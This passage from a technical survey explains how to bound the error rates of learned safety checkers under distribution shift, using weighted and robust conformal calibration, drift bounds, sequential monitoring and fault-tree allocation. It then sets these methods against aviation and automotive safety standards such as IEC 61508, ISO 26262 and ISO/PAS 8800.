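| Estimated from class probabilities and measures of the classifier's uncertainty | 6.5% |
| Estimated from class probabilities alone | 28.0% |

In the last case, the estimated weights were too close to equal, so the effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the full sample despite the problem. A low effective sample size is a sign of trouble, but a high one doesn't rule it out, because the weight model may have missed the shift.

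Weights can also be too extreme. In a simulation by Pournaderi, a poor estimation method gave a maximum weight of 36, when the true maximum was about 4. The mistakes in the weights changed the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points, because most of them were unrelated to the errors being measured. But a maximum weight of 36 required a safety margin of 20 points, twice the permitted error rate, so the bound was useless. Logistic regression, which suited this shift, gave a margin of 4.5 to 5.7 points.

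A common remedy is to cap the weights at a value B. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, show how to correct for the cap by lowering the target error rate by the average amount the cap removes, E[max(w − B, 0)]. Capping works when large weights are rare. For the subgroup with a weight of 21, a cap of 5 removes 0.0005 · 16, or 0.8 percentage points, so developers who want a 5% error rate would aim for 4.2%. For the pedestrian checker, capping the night-time weight at 3 would remove 20 points, which is far too much.

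Wang and Goel tested their method on photographs from wildlife cameras, using different cameras for calibration and use. They aimed to include the right species 80% of the time. Over 30 trials, ordinary conformal calibration fell well short on average. Weighted calibration came close to the target, and capping made the results more consistent. However, with caps of 40 and 80, the method fell significantly short.

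Weights estimated from the calibration set can give a more precise result than the true weights, as Pournaderi proves for large samples. Suppose the set happens to contain 8% night-time violations instead of the expected 10%. The true weight of 5 would give those violations too little influence, but a weight calculated from the set itself, 0.5/0.08 = 6.25, would restore their share to one half.

For images and text, getting usable weights is often the bigger problem. In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) say that estimating density ratios may be "prohibitive" for such high-dimensional data. They instead learn a threshold that varies with the input, without estimating the ratios directly. The task is easier under label shift, where there is only one weight per class. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) computes a confidence region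 for these weights and obtains a finite-sample guarantee even though the weights are unknown.

### New inputs and new meanings

Weighting by day and night assumes that the miss rates, 1% by day and 10% at night, stay the same in use. If the nights in use are rainier than those in the calibration data, the miss rate at night may be higher than 10%. Developers can weight by rain as well, but only if the calibration data include some rainy nights.

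If the calibration data include no snow, for example, a snowy picture has an infinite density ratio, and reweighting the other pictures can't show how often the checker misses pedestrians in snow. If 5% of violations in use occur in snow, the checker might miss all of them, which would raise its overall miss rate by as much as 5 percentage points. With correct weights, conformal calibration would remain safe, but the system would have to reject every snowy picture, because the new picture would hold all the weight and no threshold would meet the target.

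An estimated weight may not be large enough to have this effect. In about 2% of cases, one of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used assigned a 100% probability that an input came from the shifted data, which implies an infinite weight. They limited its probabilities to between 1% and 99% to avoid numerical problems. This is reasonable in an experiment, but in a safety system it could hide the inputs for which the calibration data are least informative.

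The meaning of a label can also change. Suppose a carmaker decides that electric scooter riders now count as pedestrians. If these riders make up 10% of violations in use and the checker misses all of them, its miss rate rises from 5.5% to about 15%. The pictures are the same, so the weights don't change. Lou and Luo warn that every statistic computed from unlabelled data can look normal when this happens. If the developers know about the new definition, they can relabel the calibration pictures and apply the same weights. If the meaning has changed without anyone noticing, only newly labelled pictures from use can show it.

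## Bounds for an unknown shift, and checks after deployment

Reweighting works only if developers know how the cases in use differ from the test cases. Often they can say only that the difference is small. They can then calculate the highest miss rate that any shift of that size could produce. Once the system is running, they can check whether its error rate stays within that limit.

### Three worst-case bounds

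Suppose a filter misses a fraction p of the violations in testing and a fraction q of those in deployment. How far q can rise above p depends on how the developers measure the distance between the two distributions of violations.

If the total variation distance is at most d, no event's probability can differ by more than d, and that includes the probability of a miss:

q ≤ p + d.

With p = 1% and d = 0.05, the miss rate in use is at most 6%.

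Limiting the density ratio to W gives the same kind of bound as for selected answers:

q ≤ W · p.

With W = 2, the miss rate is at most 2%.

The *chi-squared divergence* D is the average of (w − 1)² over the test distribution, where w is the density ratio. It allows a few violations to become much more common, provided that most do not. Let e be 1 for a missed violation and 0 for a caught one. Because w averages 1 over the test distribution, q − p is the average of (w − 1)(e − p). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of that average is at most the average of (w − 1)², which is D, times the average of (e − p)², which is p(1 − p). Therefore

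q ≤ p + √(D · p(1 − p)).

With D = 0.1, the bound is 0.01 + √(0.1 · 0.01 · 0.99), or about 4.1%. Some papers define the divergence with an extra factor of one half, and a limit of 0.1 on that version gives a bound of 5.4%.

For each of the three distances, some shift reaches the bound exactly, so the bound can't be tightened without knowing more about the shift. The bounds assume the 1% miss rate is exact. If it came from 10 misses among 1,000 violations, its upper confidence bound is 1.7%, and the three bounds become 6.7%, 3.4% and 5.8%.

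The smallest of the three numbers comes from the strongest assumption. A limit on W or D assumes that every violation in use could also have occurred in the test, because one that could not would have an infinite density ratio. A limit on total variation still allows some new kinds of violation. For example, a distance of 0.05 covers the case in which 5% of violations in use are of an entirely new kind and the filter misses them all.

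All three bounds can be far above the true miss rate, because they must hold even if the shift goes in the worst direction. When the share of pedestrians who appear at night rises from 10% to 50%, the checker's miss rate rises from 1.9% to 5.5%. That shift has a total variation distance of 0.4, a largest density ratio of 5 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.8. Someone who knew only these distances would get bounds of 42%, 9.5% and 20%, respectively.

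### Why rare errors are fragile

The table applies the same three limits to filters with different measured miss rates.

| Measured miss rate | Total variation at most 0.05 | Density ratio at most 2 | Chi-squared divergence at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| 1% | 6% | 2% | 4.1% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 5.01% | 0.02% | 0.33% |

Under the chi-squared limit, a miss rate of 10% can roughly double, but a miss rate of 0.01% can rise 33-fold. Under the total variation limit, cutting the filter's miss rate from 1% to 0.01% lowers the bound only from 6% to 5.01%.

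A shift can multiply rare errors while changing almost nothing else. In the worst case for D = 0.1 and a 1% miss rate, the violations that the filter misses become about four times as common, while those it catches become only 3% rarer. A developer looking through a few dozen violations from deployment would probably not notice the change. Only a limit on the density ratio puts the same cap on the relative increase of rare and common errors, but it is the hardest limit to justify because it must hold for every kind of violation.

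### Calibrating for the worst case

Developers can build the worst case into the filter's threshold. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this for *f-divergences*, a family of distances that includes the chi-squared divergence. The method is conformal calibration with a stricter target. It assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from one distribution, and that the deployment distribution lies within the chosen distance of it.

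To keep the miss rate at or below 5% under every shift with D ≤ 0.1, the developers solve p + √(0.1 · p(1 − p)) = 5%, which gives p = 1.35%. They then set an ordinary conformal threshold for a 1.35% target, which takes at least 74 known violations instead of the 19 needed for a 5% target. For a worst-case limit of 1%, the target is 0.084%, and the minimum rises from 99 violations to about 1,190. If the developers use total variation with d = 0.05, no threshold can guarantee 5% unless the filter rejects everything.

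The limit can apply to the inputs instead of the scores, because computing a score from an input never increases an f-divergence. It can also apply to whole runs. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) assumes a limit on the distance between the distributions of a system's trajectories in testing and in use. Small shifts can add up over a run. If each of 100 independent steps shifts by a total variation distance of 0.001, the distance for the whole run can be nearly 0.1.

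Cauchois and colleagues tested their method on real shifts, using new test sets that Recht and colleagues had built for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. Recht and colleagues had followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Ordinary conformal sets should have left out the true label for 5% of the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% of the new ImageNet pictures, but they left it out for 12% and 20%. The robust sets did better on both and were not much larger.

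### Data that drift

Many services have no single moment at which the data change. Their users' habits drift from week to week, so every calibration case comes from a slightly different distribution. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound for this situation that makes no assumption at all about the joint distribution of the data. The developers give each calibration case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new case has a weight of 1. The error rate then exceeds its target by at most

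Σ wᵢ · dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of data and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two cases.

Suppose the distribution of violations shifts by at most 0.0001 from one violation to the next, and a filter is calibrated on the latest 1,000. With equal weights, its miss rate could be 10 percentage points above the target. If each violation instead counts 1% less than the one after it, the excess is at most 2 points. But the new violation then has about 1% of the total weight, so the filter could not meet a target below 1% without rejecting everything. Reducing the weight of old data more quickly limits the effect of drift but leaves less data for calibration.

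After a sudden change, the same weights allow an excess of up to 0.99ᵏ once k new violations have arrived, which is 37% after 100 violations and 5% after 300. For a single jump between testing and use, the formula gives nearly 2d, about twice the simple total variation bound, so it is better suited to gradual drift.

Barber and colleagues tested the weights on records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a target error rate of 10%. Ordinary conformal intervals missed the true value 14.8% of the time, and weighted intervals missed it 11.0%. When the researchers shuffled the records, which removes the drift, the ordinary intervals missed it 10.1% of the time. The weights therefore help even when the rate of drift is unknown, and they preserve the guarantee when there is no drift. A numerical bound still requires a limit on the drift.

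Barber and colleagues also warn that adding a fixed amount to a very low target error rate can be a large relative increase, so low error rates are fragile here too.

### Small changes to every input

A new camera might change every picture slightly. The total variation distance between the old and new pictures could then be 1, the maximum, even if the checker's scores hardly move. To cover such changes, Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use a distance with two parameters. Every case may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of cases may change in any way.

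For a filter that rejects scores of t or higher, the worst-case miss rate is

(share of calibration violations that score below t + ε) + ρ,

if ε is measured in units of the score. Suppose the threshold is 0.30, 1% of violations score below it, and another 2% score between 0.30 and 0.35. If scores can fall by up to 0.05 and 1% of violations can change arbitrarily, the miss rate is at most 1% + 2% + 1% = 4%. With ε = 0, this is the total variation bound.

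Unlike a limit on the density ratio, the method allows inputs that were impossible in the test, but it assumes a limit on how much the score can change when the input changes a little. This limit is hard to establish for neural networks. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimating it from data gave a rather loose bound, so they used a small value that worked in practice in their experiments. Those results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover them when the pictures themselves are changed.

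They also tested the method on photographs from wildlife cameras in new positions, aiming to include the right species 90% of the time. With suitable values of ε and ρ, the method met this target using sets of about seven of the 182 possible classes. But the researchers found those values by trying many combinations on labelled pictures from the new cameras, which a developer wouldn't have before deployment. They leave estimating the two parameters automatically to future work. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, describes how to compute a safety correction from either an f-divergence or this distance, but someone has to supply the size of the shift in both cases.

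### Choosing the distance

The obvious objection to all these bounds is that nobody can justify the size of the shift they assume. The result goes from reassuring to useless if a developer assumes a total variation distance of 0.2 instead of 0.01. Cauchois and colleagues accept that finding the right level of robustness is a longstanding problem, and call it perhaps the most glaring question they leave open.

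They estimate the distance from variation within the calibration data. For each of many random directions in the input space, they find the slice of the data on which the model does worst. Each slice must contain at least a given share of the data, which was one third in one of their experiments. They then choose a distance large enough to protect the worst slices in most directions. They describe this method as well motivated but heuristic. The method cannot account for conditions that are absent from the data, and it may miss rare ones. If fog made up 1% of the data, for example, it would have little influence on a slice containing a third of the data.

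Past shifts are another guide. Rearranging the chi-squared bound gives the smallest divergence that could explain a rise in the error rate from p to q:

D ≥ (q − p)² / (p(1 − p)).

D must have been at least 0.10 for the new CIFAR-10 images, where the error rate rose from 5% to 12%, and at least 0.11 for ImageNet, where it rose from 10% to 20%. A limit of 0.1 on D is therefore not cautious for a safety claim, since even a careful attempt to collect the same kind of data again produced a shift at least that large. These two examples from image recognition are weak evidence of how far a chatbot's traffic might shift, and an attacker has no reason to stay within the range of past shifts.

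Developers can also avoid choosing a distance by reporting the largest one at which their claim survives. Cauchois and colleagues define this quantity for a given threshold, although they use it for a different purpose. For the claim that the miss rate in use is at most 5%, the limits are:

| Miss rate in the test | Total variation | Largest density ratio | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
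| 1% | 0.04 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.049 | 50 | 2.4 |

A reader can compare these numbers with familiar changes. A total variation distance of 0.04 would arise, for instance, if one violation in 25 were of a new kind that the filter always misses. The pedestrian checker's move toward night-time driving had a divergence of 1.8, which is within the limit for the filter in the second row but not for the one in the first. It would be hard to call either number a probability of safety, but a reader can use them to see which assumption about the shift to question.

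Separating the part of the shift that developers can observe from the part they can't also helps. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) points out that Cauchois and colleagues treat a change in the inputs the same way as a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The pedestrian checker's developers could correct for the share of night-time pictures by reweighting, which gives 5.5%, and keep the worst-case allowance for whatever shift remains. If the remaining distance is 0.05, the bound is 10.5%, compared with 42% when the allowance covers the whole shift.

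Developers can't easily confirm that the true distance between violations in the test and violations in use is below the limit. Measuring it requires labelled violations from use, and with those they could measure the miss rate directly. Worst-case bounds are therefore most useful before deployment, when no such labels exist.

### Testing an interval model in a new environment

Developers can check their claims against new data after deployment or during a trial in the new environment. Every check needs labels, a proxy for labels, or time to collect enough cases, and failures can occur in the meantime.

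Peper and colleagues check whether an interval model built in one environment fits another. They collect runs in the new environment, recording the true state and the network's estimate at each step. For each state of the model, they start from a uniform prior over the probabilities of the possible estimates and update it with the new counts. They calculate the posterior probability that the true probabilities lie inside the model's intervals.

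For example, suppose the interval for a detector's error rate in some state is 5% to 15%. If the new data contain 10 errors in 100 cases, the posterior probability that the rate is still inside the interval is about 90%. With 20 errors in 100, it is about 7%.

In their main test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. Under the interval model, the agent would succeed in at least 58% of runs. The researchers created new environments by adding a constant bias to the estimates, and collected 1,000 runs in each. In four environments without a bias, the method put the probability that the model still fitted at 0.65, 0.71, 0.76 and 0.78. In each of ten environments with biases from 2.45 to 3.0, it put that probability at zero.

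The separation is perfect, but these biases were easy to detect. Even the smallest cut the agent's success rate from 100% to about 50%, so counting failures alone would have revealed the problem. Peper and colleagues excluded biases between 0 and 2.45, where a sensitive test would be most useful, because they could not say conclusively whether the model still applied.

The single number for each environment is the median of the probabilities for its states. Peper and colleagues chose the median over the minimum because states with little data get low probabilities even when nothing has changed. The median is reasonable for detecting a change that affects most states, such as a constant bias, but it can stay above zero even if almost half of the states have a probability of zero. The model in this test had 576 position tiles, so the network could have become useless in the 50 tiles next to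 the barrier, where mistakes matter most, and the median would hardly have changed.

The theorem that transfers the safety guarantee to the new environment requires the posterior probability that the whole model fits, meaning that the intervals for all states are correct at once, not just the median. The method updates each state separately, so this probability is the product of the individual ones. Even if each of 576 states had a probability of 99.9%, the product would be only 56%. With typical values around 0.7, it would be practically zero, so the values of 0.65 to 0.78 are useful as scores for detecting a shift but not as confidence in the guarantee. Peper and colleagues suggest making the check more relevant to safety by concentrating it on the states with the most probability in the verification.

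Wider intervals would also make the model more likely to fit, but they would lower the success rate that the model checker can guarantee. A poor fit does not always mean danger. If better lighting made the network more accurate, its error rates could also fall outside the intervals.

### Sequential tests for a rising error rate

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a warning system should ignore harmless distribution shifts and let developers check the results continuously without raising the rate of false alarms. The paper's tests meet the second requirement by using confidence sequences.

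A simple version tests the claim that the filter's miss rate is at most 1%. The analyst starts with a score of 1. After each labelled violation, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.04/0.01 = 4 if the filter missed it, and by 0.96/0.99 ≈ 0.97 if the filter caught it. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 4% miss rate divided by its probability at a 1% miss rate. As long as the true rate is at most 1%, the score does not grow on average, and an alarm set at 20 has at most a 1/20 = 5% chance of ever going off during the life of the system.

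If the miss rate rises to 4% on the day the test begins, the alarm takes about 135 labelled violations on average. When 1% of answers are violations, reviewers have to label about 13,500 randomly chosen answers to find that many, which takes 27 days at 500 answers a day. In that time, a service that gives a million answers a day would deliver about 8,000 more violations than it would have at a 1% miss rate. If the rise comes after a long period of good results, the score may have sunk far below 1, in which case the alarm takes longer unless the analyst restarts the test periodically.

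*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses the case where no labels arrive. Any such method needs a substitute for the labels, such as another model's prediction of when the checker is wrong, and that prediction may also fail under the shift.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of only raising an alarm, a system can adjust its threshold as labels arrive. As Barber and colleagues describe it, the method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, *adaptive conformal inference*, compares the error rate so far with the target and then makes the next prediction stricter or more lenient. In its usual form, the level αₜ used to set the threshold changes after each labelled case:

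αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

For a filter with a 5% target and γ = 0.01, each missed violation lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, and each caught one raises it by 0.05 points. If the level reaches zero or less, the filter rejects everything until it has recovered. Adding up the changes over T violations gives

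average miss rate = α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(γT), with t = T.

The level starts at 5% and cannot fall below −0.95%, so the average miss rate over T violations is at most 5% + 5.95/T, or 5.6% after 1,000 violations. This bound holds for any sequence of violations, even one chosen by an attacker, and requires no assumption about the size of the shift.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average, however. Suppose the filter first meets 1,000 blatant violations and catches them all. Its level rises from 5% to 55%, so the threshold becomes very lenient. If the violations then become subtle, the filter can miss 58 in a row before the level drops below zero. The average miss rate over all 1,058 violations is 5.5%, close to the target, even though the filter missed all of the last 58. This may be acceptable for a harm that users can undo, but not for a car that fails to detect pedestrians on the first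 foggy morning of the year, however good its average was over the summer.

The method also needs data on every miss. If reviewers see only the answers the filter rejected, they record catches but no misses, and each catch makes the filter more lenient.

### A new controller after a shift

A vehicle or robot may be able to compensate for a worse checker by behaving more cautiously. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (Fan and Lin, 2025) extends DeepDECS, which uses confusion matrices to design a controller, so that it can redesign the controller while the robot is operating.

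Their example shows how quickly a calculated guarantee can become outdated. At first, the robot's network misses 10 of 210 collision courses (4.8%), and the model checker computes a 93.5% probability of a safe move. In a later window of 2,500 cases, the network misses 1,200 of 1,300 collision courses (92.3%). With the new error rates and the old controller, the probability of a safe move falls to 78.8%. This is slightly worse than ignoring the network, since the model puts the robot on a collision course only 20% of the time. The recalculation may be too optimistic, because it still uses a collision-course rate of 25% of encounters, although collision courses made up 52% of the cases in the window.

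The system regularly tests its network on the latest labelled cases. If accuracy falls below 90%, or the robot violates its requirements for safety or speed, the system retrains the network, measures a new confusion matrix and uses the model checker PRISM to choose a new controller. A second copy of the network keeps the robot running while this happens.

Fan and Lin simulated about 150,000 moves with a network deliberately trained on a tiny part of the input space. They compared their system with one that never repaired itself and one that guessed at random. In one experiment the inputs came from the whole space, and in the other they moved gradually away from the training data.

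| | With repair | Without repair | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe moves, inputs from the whole space | 90.5% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
| Safe moves, wandering inputs | 91.3% | 82.5% | 84.1% |
| Network accuracy, inputs from the whole space | 85.9% | 68.6% | 50.1% |
| Network accuracy, wandering inputs | 80.2% | 70.6% | 50.0% |

Repair brought the robot back above its requirement of 90% safe moves on average and barely slowed it down. Without repair, the robot did worse than it did with random guesses, which made it wait more often.

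The averages include the periods between a shift and the repair, when the robot still used a controller designed for error rates that no longer applied. The new guarantees are also weaker than the original one. Fan and Lin add cases that the old network got wrong to the data for the new confusion matrix, so its error rates may not match those in operation, and they give no confidence intervals for those rates. Even with repair, the network's average accuracy in both experiments stayed below the system's 90% alarm threshold, so by that criterion the shift was never fully repaired.

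## Dividing a system's failure target among its parts

The calculations so far start from a checker's measured error rate and work toward a failure probability for the whole system. Safety engineers usually work in the other direction, first deciding how often a hazard may occur and then dividing that rate among the parts that could cause it. For a learned checker, this would set a maximum miss rate before anyone has trained it.

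### How often a hazard may occur

Civil aviation's best-known target, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, came from a division of this kind. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces it to the certification of Concorde. British officials estimated in the 1960s that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. So they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 such hazards and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

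The FAA's current limits depend on how bad the failure would be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

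*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The system has to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do, by a chosen margin. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative.

In one example, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. The rate of deaths from this scenario is

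(scenarios per hour) · P(system fails to react) · P(collision) · P(death).

The scenario occurs once in 50 hours, a collision is certain if the system doesn't react, and one collision in ten is fatal. A system that never reacted would therefore cause 0.002 deaths per hour. If the engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system may fail to react in at most one encounter in two million.

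Some hazards don't need such a requirement. Werling and colleagues estimate that a tree falls just in front of the car rarely enough for them to accept the risk without a countermeasure. In another example, automatic lane changes would need an unrealistically low failure rate, so the engineers drop the feature.

### Fault trees and three detectors

Engineers divide the permitted rate with a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts from the hazard and branches into its possible causes. If any one of several causes can produce the hazard, they join the branches with an "or" gate and keep the sum of the causes' probabilities within the permitted total. If the hazard requires several failures at once, they use an "and" gate and multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two failures. If the first has a one in 1,000 chance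 of being present unnoticed, the second may occur at a rate of up to 10⁻⁶ per hour, because the product is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains that engineers can combine the probabilities of a hazard's causes to get the hazard's probability or, in reverse, divide the hazard's permitted probability among its causes. The learned component's share becomes its reliability target, and developers may have to retrain the component several times to reach it.

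Suppose a car may fail to brake when necessary at most once in a million hours, and it needs to brake for an obstacle once an hour. If detection is allotted all of the allowed failures, the detectors together may miss at most one obstacle in a million. Showing that a single detector meets this target would require testing it on about three million obstacles without a miss.

Now suppose the car has three detectors and brakes if any of them reports an obstacle. It then fails to brake only if all three miss. If each misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, the probability is

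0.01 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 10⁻⁶,

which meets the target exactly. A 1% limit takes only 299 obstacles with none missed for each detector. If the brakes and the computer need half of the budget, each detector may miss at most 0.79%.

This arrangement also brakes for every false alarm from any detector. To avoid that, engineers often require two of the three to agree before the system brakes. But then two misses are enough for a failure, and with 1% miss rates the system fails on about 0.03% of demands, 300 times the target. To meet the target, each detector would have to miss fewer than 0.06% of obstacles.

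### Shared causes

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the detectors miss independently. Suppose a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause shared by all three, such as an object that none of their developers thought to include in the training data. All three detectors then miss on at least 0.1 · 1% = 0.1% of demands.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Probability that all three miss | Compared with the target |
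|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001% | equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0002% | twice |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | about 100 times |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | about 1,000 times |

A fourth detector with the same weakness would not help. If a tenth of the misses remain shared, each of the three detectors can miss at most one obstacle in 100,000, which is only ten times the rate allowed for a single detector working alone.

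This can happen even if the detectors share no defect. Suppose each misses 19% of obstacles in fog and 0.05% otherwise, and 5% of braking demands occur in fog. Each then misses about 1% on average. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, all three miss on 0.05 · 0.19³, or about 0.034%, of demands. That is roughly 340 times the target, because fog makes all three unreliable at the same time.

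*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) tested whether neural networks err independently on three simple image datasets, including handwritten characters and small photographs. The networks' errors were correlated, and the combined system performed far worse than independence predicts. Cameras, radar and laser scanners should share fewer weaknesses than several networks given the same kind of image. But Werling and colleagues note that radar and laser systems can both have trouble separating a stationary object from its background.

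Werling and colleagues also show how much data an assumption of independence appears to save. In their example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two sensors detect the pedestrian. Assuming independence, they estimate that the car fails to brake in 1.1 of 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete system to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many. However, even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in 1,000 encounters, the data would establish only, at 95% confidence, that double misses happen less than 0.3% of the time, a limit about 270 times the estimate. They present the calculation as a first analysis and add dependence between sensors later.

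Aviation has a stricter rule, under which no single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. The FAA counts any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other" as a single failure. If a catastrophe would follow when three learned detectors all missed, their developers would have to show that the detectors fail independently before they could multiply the detectors' miss probabilities.

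### Rates for hardware, rigour for software

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Werling and colleagues reproduce its numerical ranges:

| Level | Failures per demand, for functions rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
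| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The braking function in the example, with one permitted failure in a million hours, is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

The automotive standard ISO 26262 has its own levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. Engineers look up the level in a table, using classes for how often the situation arises, how well people can control it and how severe the harm would be, rather than calculating a permitted rate. The standard's usual limits on random hardware failures are 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C. The two standards can lead to quite different levels. In the partly blocked lane, the permitted rate of failures to react is 0.02 · 5 · 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4, but ISO 26262 assigns only ASIL B, which doesn't require calculating hardware failure rates.

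The numbers in both standards apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn-out chip. Identical chips fail at different times, and engineers can measure their failure rate. A software fault is *systematic*. It is a design mistake present in every copy, and the same conditions trigger it every time. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), safety standards treat all software faults as systematic and don't apply the probability targets to them. The FAA similarly reserves its numbers for "statistically controllable" causes.

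*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) quotes two other standards on this point. The aviation software standard DO-178C says the likelihood of a software error "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures". The US military's MIL-STD-882E calls determining a software function's failure probability "difficult at best".

Software developers therefore get a list of required activities instead of a failure rate, and the list grows with the severity of a possible failure. For ASIL B, the list includes tests that execute every line and branch, and automatic analysis of the code. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) applies the same approach to learned components and assigns them the strictest level if a development fault could be catastrophic.

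The approach still involves an unstated probability. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes increasingly rigorous techniques as the established way to reduce the risk of software failure. Werling and colleagues write that experience shows such measures reduce the probability of faults to a level acceptable for the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Nobody measures that probability for each project.

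### Why a learned component fits neither scheme

Developers can measure a pedestrian detector's miss rate, just as they can measure a chip's failure rate. But the detector's misses depend on the picture it gets, not on wear. The detector and every copy of it make the same mistake on the same picture, so its errors look random only because the pictures vary.

Development rigour doesn't fit either. A single picture may execute every line of a neural network's code, so full code coverage doesn't show which pedestrians the network misses. ISO 26262 also expects developers to correct every error they find. Werling and colleagues give the example of requiring a system to detect each pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current system always does this, and intensive testing will always find more violations.

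IEC 61508 discourages AI at SIL 2 and above, but sources disagree on how much this covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) treats it as a general recommendation against AI, which could make a system less predictable and harder to verify. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the entry concerns AI for fault correction, and they consider a system whose main function uses AI to be a different case. The standard's wording supports their narrower interpretation, although the worries about predictability and verification apply to any neural network.

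Braband and Schäbe, of Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose giving the learned component part of the budget for random dangerous failures, which requires its behaviour to be statistically predictable. An assessor would have to check that the mathematical model suits the task, that the training data represent the conditions of use and that the developers have calculated the error probability with confidence bounds. They demonstrate the calculation on a classifier that separates two groups with normally distributed measurements. They call the example academic because it assumes normality, which developers would have to justify in practice.

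*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* considers the opposite solution, extending the lists of required activities to AI. Each SIL would have its own measures for a given kind of AI, which should be as effective as the existing measures for ordinary software. But the standards don't define how to measure effectiveness, so it would be hard to tell whether the new lists achieve this.

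### The standards for learned components

Standards bodies have begun to fill the gap. This was the position in 2026:

| Document | Status | A number for the learned component? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Yes, but with little guidance on deriving it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024, marked for revision in February 2026 | Yes, derived from the vehicle's target |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Sets no requirements |
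| ISO/IEC TS 22440, its successor | Part 3 still a committee draft in April | Depends on the final text of Part 1 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition published in 2023 | Possible, if the developer can defend it |
| EASA's AI specifications | First proposal in 2025, second planned for 2026 | Would enter through the aircraft's safety assessment |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft in 2025, publication planned for June 2026 | Would enter through the aircraft's safety assessment |

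ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system performs too poorly, for example when a camera system misses a pedestrian. For cars that drive without constant supervision, the standard suggests dividing a risk limit for the vehicle into performance requirements for its components. Werling and colleagues complain that the standard is vague about how to do this.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), has clauses on limiting how often an AI component's output is inadequate, on choosing metrics and thresholds, and on the role of numerical targets and qualitative arguments. A miss rate derived from a fault tree could fit naturally in this standard. However, Werling and colleagues say it assumes that someone has already divided the vehicle's target under the older standards, which don't explain how. The development methods ISO/PAS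 8800 recommends also don't vary with the integrity level.

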